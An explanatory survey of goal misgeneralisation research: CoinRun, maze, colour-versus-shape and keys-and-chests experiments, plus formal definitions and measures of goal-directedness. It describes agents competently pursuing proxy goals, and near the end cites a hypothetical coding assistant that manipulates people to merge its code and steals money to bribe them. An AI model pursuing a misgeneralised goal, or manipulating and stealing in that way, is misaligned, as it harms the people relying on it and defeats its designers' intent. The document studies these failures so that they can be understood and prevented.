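An agent that ends up at the right-hand wall may have learned to go to the wall, or just to keep moving right. In an ordinary level both produce the same behaviour, because the wall stops the agent. Koch and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They called moving right an "action space proxy" because it is simple to state in terms of the agent's own actions, and they suspected that the network learned it for that simplicity. The coin is yellow and looks the same in every level, so difficulty recognising it is unlikely to explain the agent's behaviour.

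The critic gave them another way to look at the question. Leaving aside the rescaling of rewards during training, the right prediction in an ordinary CoinRun level is roughly

V = 10 × P × 0.999ᵏ,

where P is the chance of reaching the coin alive, k is the number of steps this takes and 0.999 is the discount factor. Suppose the agent still has four obstacles ahead, survives each with a probability of 0.95 and needs another 200 steps. V is then 10 × 0.815 × 0.819, or about 6.7. With no obstacles left and five steps to go, it is about 9.95. A good critic therefore has to raise its prediction when the end of the level comes into view. In training, that picture always contains both the coin and the wall, and either of them would serve as the signal.

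*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) had seemed to show that the critic in a CoinRun network responded to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's prediction. They also ran the network from the 2020 analysis in the modified game. Like their own network, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it hit the coin by accident. The analysis of ordinary levels had therefore suggested that the network was pursuing the coin, but its behaviour in the modified levels showed that it was not.

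Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with the tools, pointed out a weakness of this comparison in a comment. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the modified levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the pictures differed in more than the coin's position. He also noted that the team had used the modified levels to select which of the network's internal features to examine. A coin feature could have had some effect on the prediction but been too weak to be selected.

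The team also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's prediction. The end wall stood out in both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally stood out too. These maps do not reliably show whether a pixel raises or lowers the prediction. Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

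Their forum post describes a more direct test, which tracked the critic's output through a single run with the coin moved. The prediction rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall than when it came near the coin. Shimi asked whether the same was true of other runs. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues used a much larger sample (n = 950), in which the critic's value rose at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there. The critic therefore did not need a visible coin to predict a reward.

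Taken alone, this would suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, so that the agent could continue to the right. The critic's value was highest at the wall. If the actor had been heading for the places the critic valued most, the agent should have stopped there or come back. It went through the wall in all 114 trials, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%.

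The actor, then, had learned something closer to "move right", and the critic something closer to "the wall means reward". But the permeable wall test is weaker evidence about the actor than the perfect score suggests. In training, the agent never had to decide what to do after reaching the end, because taking the coin there ended the episode. An actor that had learned to go to the wall would have had no practice in staying there, and might also have kept going. The test does show that the agent's behaviour doesn't follow the critic's values.

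### How one network can learn two proxies

The actor and the critic can differ, even though they share most of a network and learn from the same episodes, because they have different tasks. The sight of the wall is very informative for predicting reward, but it hardly matters for choosing an action, because for most of a level the best action is some way of moving right, whether or not the wall is in view.

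The critic's predictions help the actor learn this. Suppose that early in training, while the agent still moves fairly randomly, the critic predicts 2.0 at a point in the middle of a level, 2.1 slightly to the right of it and 1.9 slightly to the left. Ignoring the discount, a step to the right produces an error of +0.1 and a step to the left an error of −0.1, so PPO makes the step to the right more likely. The same thing happens in thousands of levels, with all kinds of scenery and usually no wall in view. The common feature of these updates is the direction of movement.

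This also fits a suggestion that Koch and colleagues took from Hubinger's earlier work, that a network is more likely to learn a proxy if the reward is rare and the proxy gives frequent feedback. The agent is rewarded for the coin at most once per episode, whereas the critic can register progress to the right at almost every step.

After training, the actor alone determines the agent's actions. The critic's predictions affected behavior only through PPO's updates during training, so a high value at the wall does not keep the agent there. The disagreement between the two would not have shown in the ordinary game, where the wall is solid and the coin is in front of it. There, an actor that always pushes right gets the coin, and a critic that predicts a reward at the wall is accurate.

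## Which feature the agent follows when several point to the target

The CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue the coin, the wall or the direction "right", because the training levels rewarded all three equally. Other experiments set up the competing clues more deliberately, which makes it easier to study why the agent follows one clue over another. The clues may be an object and a place, or an object's colour and its shape. A clue can also be another player's behaviour, or a tool the agent needs to earn the reward.

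### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues built Hubinger's maze experiment on Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The level generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every square walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall between squares that are already connected, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two squares. The game normally places the cheese at random, but the researchers modified the training levels so that it was always in the top right corner. When they tested the agent with the cheese at random spots again, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

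Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

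This is less surprising if the agent can combine the two clues. In training, an agent that ran to the corner and stopped would often miss the cheese, but one that headed for the top right and then looked for cheese would find it every time. The only drawback of this strategy is an occasional detour. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 20 steps lowers the return by 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. In the test, such an agent would still set off for the top right when the cheese was somewhere else. The performance scores for this series don't show whether the agents had learned this strategy, because they don't include routes.

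Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy comes so close to the highest expected return that training may produce that policy.

The combined strategy could also explain why much less variation was enough in CoinRun, where DeepMind's agent needed only coins spread over the last fifth of the level. An agent that runs right and takes the coin when close to it passes every part of the level, so it does well wherever the coin is and would seem to have learned the intended goal. A mouse heading for the corner never gets close to most of the maze, so the same strategy would look like a proxy there.

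### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so that its location was not a clue. The test levels instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the only route to the gem led through the red line. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 82% and 94%.

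In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, which does not determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. Neither choice is therefore an error in itself, and going for the gem is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

A simple explanation for the result is that colour is present in every pixel, while the network has to combine several pixels to detect a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

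Ramanauskas and Şimşek first ran the original code and found that shrinking the images could erase the line or the gem. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the network receives it, so in the largest mazes, which have 25 by 25 squares, each square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore consider the original preference for the gem "relatively weak" evidence.

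Missing lines probably don't explain all of it, though. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem would be visible in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of levels, and both or neither would be visible in another 50%. An agent with no preference that takes whichever object it can see, and chooses at random when it sees both or neither, would take the gem in 40% + 25% = 65% of levels, well short of 89%.

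### A thousand agents and three colour channels

To study the preference properly, Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the game. They used five-by-five mazes in which both objects were always visible, and drew new lines and gems in pure colours. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each batch, only the random seed varied, which determined the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on.

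The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other in 1,000 unseen levels. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object first about 20% of the time, so even an agent with a firm preference can score only about 80%. They measured competence by average episode length. A trained agent typically took 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96.

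Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference and were just as competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the same agents a green line instead of a red one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

Their explanation is that the network receives colour as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, rather than "yellow" as a single property. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows.

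| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. If an agent that relies on green has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there. If it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both, but it should take the line, which looks exactly like the target it trained on. An experimenter would conclude from the first test alone that this agent follows colour, and from the second alone that it follows shape.

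To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as preferred green, but many had no strong preference and had apparently learned to use both channels. An agent's choice between the two lines also helped to predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. This supports the explanation well, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship.

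One batch contradicts the simple version of their account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the target appeared only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralisation because the agents had no choice of channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers could not explain why. In another test, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of runs, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. If so, the green component of a yellow line may have led some of them to avoid it too.

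A final batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, which shows up in all three color channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines in the test were red, green or blue. If an unusual preference occurs in one agent in 512, an experimenter who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

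### Following a partner into negative reward

The competing clues in the mazes are all visible features of the level, whereas the clue for Google DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent was another player's behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's training in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres, and the program picks the correct order of the spheres at random at the start of each episode. The agent earns a positive reward for visiting the next correct sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one.

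In some training episodes, the expert bot disappeared at a random moment, and the agent learned to continue in the same order without it. By the end of training, the agent usually got the order right on its first attempt.

In the test, the misleading bot stayed in the game throughout and visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it around the obstacles as skilfully as before and collected one negative reward after another. Moving at random or doing nothing would usually have earned a total reward of 0 or 1. The researchers also turned the agent's picture upside down, which caused a capability failure in which the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

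The agent didn't respond to rewards it could observe. Training had ended, so a negative reward no longer changed the policy and was only another number in the input. To respond to it, the agent would have needed to learn during training that this number could mean "stop following". It had probably had little opportunity to learn this, because its partners in training had always been right.

The training method may also have made following easier to learn. Besides choosing actions, the network had to predict where its partner was relative to itself. This extra task didn't reward following, but it required the network to keep track of the partner. The researchers wanted agents to learn from others and were not trying to produce a failure, so this is a more natural example than a maze with the cheese moved on purpose.

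### Collecting keys for their own sake

Langosco and colleagues implemented Barnett's keys-and-chests proposal as an experiment in a modified version of Heist, another Procgen maze game. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. As in the proposal, only opening a chest earned a reward.

Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. Each key opens one chest, so it makes sense to pick up every key. In a test level with six keys and three chests, a fourth key is worthless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game shows the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

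The agent came close to the pure key collector that Barnett had predicted, but it also opened chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting extra keys loses little reward. If they delay the last chest by 50 steps, its discounted value falls by only about 5%. Trying to pick up the keys in the display loses much more, because the agent never opens the remaining chests.

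A similar failure can happen without any change to the levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues used a 14-by-14 grid with apples, monsters and shields. An apple gives a reward of +1. Colliding with a monster gives −1, unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields give no reward. One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

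These agents failed only partially, collecting somewhat too many shields and too few apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on short episodes had also been rewarded for every apple and never for a shield, but this was not enough to make them stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

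### Explanations for the winning feature

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it gives more frequent feedback, or because it uses features that are simpler or suit the network better. Which feature the agent follows may also be due to chance, which can be assessed using the experiments with many random seeds.

Frequent feedback is a plausible explanation for the keys. The agent picks up a key more often than it opens a chest while a key remains to be found, and in training each key reliably leads to a reward soon afterwards. Shields are similar, because they prevent a loss whenever monsters are near. But this explanation does not work for the corner, which the mouse reaches at most once per episode, just like the cheese. It also cannot explain the choice between colour and shape, because the agent meets both at the same moment,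 when it reaches the line.

Simplicity is a more plausible explanation for the agent's preference for the corner. The corner is in the same place in every level, whereas the cheese is a small object that the network has to find in the picture. The low resolution may also have made the corner the more reliable clue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often lines and gems disappeared, but they didn't measure this for cheese. If the cheese also disappeared in some training levels, an agent that looked for it would sometimes have been unable to see it, while an agent that went to the corner would always have succeeded. Part of the preference for the corner would then be a sensible response to the rewards.

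Simplicity is a difficult concept to use because people tend to decide what was simple after seeing what the network learned. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) make the idea more precise by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They varied both in artificial datasets to study when a network relies too much on a feature that is more available but less predictive.

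This distinction fits the series with the growing corner region. As the region grew, the corner became a less reliable predictor of the target's position but remained just as easy to find. An agent that weighs both properties should keep relying on location for some time and stop only when it has become a poor guide.

Researchers still have to measure availability independently of the outcome. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The network quickly learns features that line up with the kernel's dominant patterns. In principle, a researcher could use this to compare "corner" with "cheese" before training an agent. But both studies concern networks that classify examples, while an agent's own movements also determine which examples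 it learns from.

Which feature the agent follows also depends on the network and its input format. A yellow line reaches the network as two identical lines in separate channels, and which one the network uses can determine whether it appears to prefer colour or shape. A designer who described the features only as people see them, with one yellow line, would have missed this competition between channels.

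Chance seems to matter most when two features are almost equally available. The red and green channels show the same yellow line, and which channel an agent uses depends largely on the random seed. In the corner maze, agents followed location in every seed that Langosco and colleagues describe, but a few consistent runs don't rule out that an agent would occasionally learn to follow the cheese.

### Predicting the winner from the training history

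In 2022, Shah and colleagues wrote in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their account could not be used to predict whether training would produce the intended goal or another one. In 2026, Brown and Young tried to predict this directly, using objects that combined a colour with a shape. They trained some agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and trained others to reach one kind and then a different one. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

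The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Training did not ensure this, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

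Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Resolution may partly explain the difference, because each maze square in Brown and Young's pictures was 16 pixels wide, which made shapes much easier to recognise than in the largest Procgen mazes. But squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes were nearly as wide, at about 13 pixels, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The networks, colours and shapes also differed between the experiments, so none of them supports a general rule about whether agents follow colour or shape.

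The strength of each feature matters more. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young's model represents this with a table of similarities between features. These are the fitted entries for the three features involved.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.52 | −0.41 | 0.35 |
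| Cross | −0.41 | 8.88 | −0.79 |
| Diamond | 0.35 | −0.79 | 3.50 |

In the model, the value a feature gains from training on an object is proportional to the sum of the feature's similarities to the object's colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to take an object the further its value exceeds the other's. For a red cross, the gain is proportional to 4.52 − 0.41, or 4.1, for "red" and to 8.88 − 0.41, or 8.5, for "cross". For a red diamond, it is proportional to 4.9 for "red" and 3.9 for "diamond", so the model reproduces both preferences.

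The model also shows why training history matters. Training raises the value of the target only until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 in the fitted model. Suppose that all values start at zero and that each stage continues until the target reaches this level. After training on a red diamond, "red" has a value of 0.80 and "cross" has a value of −0.20, so a red cross already has a value of 0.60. A second stage of training on a red cross then adds only 0.83.

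| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 1.43 |

Both agents value the red cross equally and would perform equally well at the end of training, but the first mainly follows crosses and the second mainly follows red. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in the real agents. When two successive targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew, and the second target's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. They also found that preferences from the first stage persisted when the second target shared no features with the first.

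This is very similar to the blocking between landmarks in the simulated water maze. Brown and Young point out that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts the same effect. This effect gives some support to the idea that a proxy learned early can keep an agent from learning the intended goal later, even after the training levels change.

The full model predicted the direction of preference correctly in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near ties, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the model, but the full model's average error was almost as low on training histories they had held back. When they fit it to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two, the error was moderately larger.

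The accuracy drops to 79.0% if the comparison considers only the relative preference between the two objects and ignores how often the agent reached neither. Brown and Young also used a single network design and trained only one agent for each training history, so they did not measure how much a preference would change with a different seed. Fitting the similarity table required data from almost 300 trained agents, so someone with a new game or network would first have to train and test many agents to find out which features the network learns most easily.

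The targets appeared at random positions throughout training, so location never competed with colour or shape. The model can predict whether an agent will prefer a blue cross to a red diamond, but it does not include location, so it cannot predict when a mouse will follow the cheese instead of going to the top right corner.

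## When going to the wrong place counts as having a wrong goal

A network trained with the cheese in the top right corner runs to that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. This failure can be described in two ways. The agent may have a wrong goal, reaching the corner, and pursue it. Or training may have produced a shortcut, a rule that responds to location instead of cheese, and "goal" is just an observer's name for what the rule does. Both descriptions fit the run, but they lead to different predictions. If a wall blocks the usual route, an agent with a goal should find another way to the corner, whereas a shortcut rule may stop working.

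Psychologists use moved targets to distinguish goals from habits, and they would interpret the mouse's behaviour differently. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine flexibly with new knowledge. It gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. When the water is moved, psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old place, and suspect a habit if it keeps going there.

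By this standard, the mouse that keeps running to the empty corner has a habit. The comparison with rats isn't entirely fair, because a rat can learn during the test that the water has gone, while the network's policy is fixed. The mouse's persistence shows that it isn't pursuing the cheese, but not whether it is pursuing the corner or just reacting to what it sees.

### Explaining a path by a goal or by a rule

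Langosco and colleagues turn this into a question about prediction. They adapt a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that people can explain a system mechanically or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that the second approach is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

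Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe with or without a goal. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. "It wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of this network than a list of its weights. The network can play well without searching ahead, so an agent in this sense can be purely reactive.

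The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, written τ. The first is the agent mixture. The researchers list candidate reward functions R, give each a prior weight η(R), and calculate how probable the path would be for a policy that pursued R with occasional mistakes. They then take the weighted sum:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).

The second is the device mixture. A device is a fixed rule d that turns an observation into an action, also with occasional mistakes. The calculation is otherwise the same:

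p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns a low reward in the test and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its test paths. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals by giving more weight to reward functions that better predict the path.

### Four scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues applied the definition to their 20 by 20 grid. Each candidate reward is given for reaching one particular square, except one that is given for reaching the target wherever it is. The table gives negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

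| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved, shortest path to the old place (goal misgeneralisation) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, mostly random moves (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Target moved, shortest path to the target | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

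Longer paths tend to get higher numbers under either explanation, so the useful comparison is within a row. For the misgeneralising path, the gap of 15.9 means that the path is about e^15.9, or 8 million, times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The path that follows the moved target is just as clearly an agent's, but it isn't a failure because it earns a high reward.

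The verdict on the capability failure is much weaker. The device mixture is ahead by only about 3, and it also explains the path badly. Its score is almost exactly what guessing at random among four options would give for 50 moves, which is 50 × ln 4 = 69.3. The path is classed as a device's because no goal explains it, not because anyone has found the rule behind it. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, against 138.6 for random guessing.

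Langosco and colleagues scripted the misgeneralising path to match what they saw in the maze experiment. A perfect shortest path to a fixed square is the easiest case for a method whose candidate goals are squares. The table therefore shows that the definition gives sensible results when the answer is already known. It doesn't show that the maze and CoinRun networks are agents in this sense, because the researchers didn't calculate the mixtures for them. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

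The comparison also favoured agents. The agent mixture used the agent's position and the layout of the grid, and the calculation found the shortest paths. According to the paper's appendix, a device observed only the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). In the original method, a device's input also includes its last move, so it can follow a rule such as "carry on until there is a wall ahead, then turn". Neither kind of device can reliably reach a distant square.

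### Is "keep moving right" a goal?

The CoinRun agent ran through the permeable wall, which suggested that its actor had learned to keep moving right rather than to reach a particular place. Even a very limited device can follow that rule, so this is a good case for testing how much the verdict that an agent has a wrong goal depends on what devices can observe.

One example is a path of 15 moves straight to the right across an open 20 by 20 grid, ending at the edge. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, with all 400 squares as equally likely goals, essentially one goal fits the path. This divides the path's probability by 400, and allowing for mistakes divides it by another 16, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1 in 6,400. A device that observes only its last move and the cell ahead sees the same thing at every step, a last move to the right and an empty cell.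 The device mixture soon gives another move to the right a high probability, and it gives the whole path a probability of 1 in 816.

If the device also observes its exact position, each square is a new situation. The prior makes every possible table of responses equally likely, so moving right on one square gives no reason to expect the same move on the next. The probability falls to (1/4)^15, or about 1 in a billion.

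| What a device can observe | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last move and type of cell ahead | 8.8 | 6.7 | About 0.1 |
| Exact position as well | 8.8 | 20.8 | Above 0.9999 |

Giving devices more information therefore makes the same straight line look more like the pursuit of a goal, because the prior is spread evenly over response tables. A prior that favoured short rules could reverse the verdict again, since "always go right" is a very short rule. Orseau and colleagues discuss such priors and treat the result as subjective, dependent on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

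The choice of candidate rewards matters just as much. In the general definition, a reward can depend on the agent's action as well as its position. If the candidates include a reward for the action "right", moving right counts as pursuing that reward. But any fixed rule can be made to count as pursuing a goal this way, because we can always define a reward for doing what the rule does. Restricting the rewards to squares, as in the grid calculation, avoids this problem, but then "right" can't be expressed as a goal.

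The case for a goal is stronger in the maze than in CoinRun. The mouse reaches the same corner in thousands of different layouts, which it could not do by simply reacting to the cell ahead. "It is going to the top right corner" probably predicts its route in a new maze better than any short list of reactions would. In CoinRun, the short rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" covers most of what the agent does, and calling this a goal adds little.

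### Shah's definition

Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure without mixtures or rewards, so that it applies to any learning system. Their definition has two parts:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.
- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

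Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs if the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition, which uses mixtures, doesn't require this capability. If shrinking the picture erased the cheese, a mouse that went to the corner could still satisfy Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it would earn little reward on a path that looks like an agent's. Shah and colleagues' definition would class this as a capability failure, since no amount of tuning could make the mouse find cheese that it can't see. Researchers could check the CoinRun agent's capability by training it briefly with the coin moved and seeing whether it learned to collect the coin much faster than a new network.

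Shah and colleagues explicitly don't require the model to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. In their examples, they want the goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible. They accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

In one of their examples, the system does contain an explicit goal. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that reproduce the past choices of a user, Alice. She chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8.

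| Flight | Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first, but the learned set treats high prices and night flights as advantages. Anyone can see the wrong goal in the three numbers, and changing them would change what the assistant books. It isn't obvious whether the maze network contains such numbers, or where they would be.

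The definition is broad enough to include image classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow, and it then labelled any picture with snow as "wolf". They also cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. They interpret these as misgeneralised goals of detecting snow and rulers. Most people would just say the classifiers had learned the wrong feature.

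### The shortcut objection

The main argument against talking about goals is that this kind of failure is not peculiar to agents. Langosco and colleagues themselves connect their results to two lines of work on networks in general: Geirhos and colleagues (2020) on shortcuts, and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) on underspecification, in which many different patterns explain the training data equally well. Going to the corner and going to the cheese fit the training data equally well, so the result is a textbook case of underspecification.

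The objection is persuasive because the simpler account explains almost everything in these experiments. A network that locates its destination by position will go to the corner, just as a network that recognises wolves by snow will mislabel a husky in the snow. In both cases, the obvious remedy is to train on examples that separate the two features. If we already know that the mouse follows location, saying it has a "goal" doesn't help us predict where it will go.

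Attributing a goal to a path can also mislead. One path that Orseau and colleagues tested moves along the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains it much better than a goal does, with a score of 20.1 for the device mixture against 45.6 for the agent mixture (lower is better). Yet they note that an observer might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". The agent mixture covered four possible destinations, so it was unlikely to do well on this path, but the warning about how easily people see purposes is fair.

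Researchers who use the term "goal misgeneralisation" accept that it is a special case of poor generalisation, but argue that competent failures deserve separate attention because their consequences differ. An agent that breaks down can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills can use them to reach much worse outcomes. The sphere-visiting agent did this on a small scale when it followed a misleading partner.

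This is a good reason to separate competent failures from incompetent ones. It is a weaker reason to call the competent ones wrong goals, because a shortcut rule followed just as skilfully would have lost the sphere-visiting agent as much reward. Whether a system has a wrong goal or a shortcut rule becomes important when something stands between it and the outcome. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code, and eventually steals money to bribe them. They consider the story implausible as written, but it shows the kind of behaviour they fear. A snow detector would never do anything like this, because the danger depends on a system that finds new means to the same end. The mouse's ability to reach the corner of the maze by new routes is only mild evidence of that.

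### Measuring goal-directedness

Later work has replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions. They consider pursuers of the goal at every level of competence, pick the one that best predicts the system's actions, and subtract the score for guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure is

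max over π′ of E[log π′(action) − log(1/n)],

where π′ is one of these pursuers, n is the number of possible actions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

In the simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

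The same arithmetic gives a small moved-target test. Suppose the cheese was always on the right in training and the mouse learned to always go right.

| Candidate goal | Training: cheese always on the right | Test: cheese on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| End up on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In training, the measure can't distinguish the two goals. In the test, the cheese no longer helps predict what the mouse does, so the score for the cheese goal falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the situation as a limitation and cite the goal misgeneralisation experiments. They suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when the situation changes.

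Another limitation, also seen with the CoinRun agent, is that the researcher has to decide in advance which outcomes count. If the candidate goals can refer to the policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 for the goal "get the cheese". The paper notes that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random behaviour would fix this.

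One of their experiments shows how inferring a goal from behaviour can go wrong. They calculated the best policies for a small grid in which the rewarded region covered one to four squares. As the region grew, the task became easier, so success was weaker evidence of purpose and the policies scored lower for directedness towards the real reward. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policies always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those mattered. An observer could have concluded that the policies had this narrower goal, even though they were optimal for the real one.

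*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how goal-directed a policy is by taking the ratio of its probabilities under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other.

Neither of these measures says whether a low score is due to a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system with the best it could do given its abilities:

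GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given its abilities − random return).

A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The researchers tested eight language models in March and April 2025. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements. They separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block. Most models did worse on the full task than this accuracy allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are now old, and the method matters more here than the scores.

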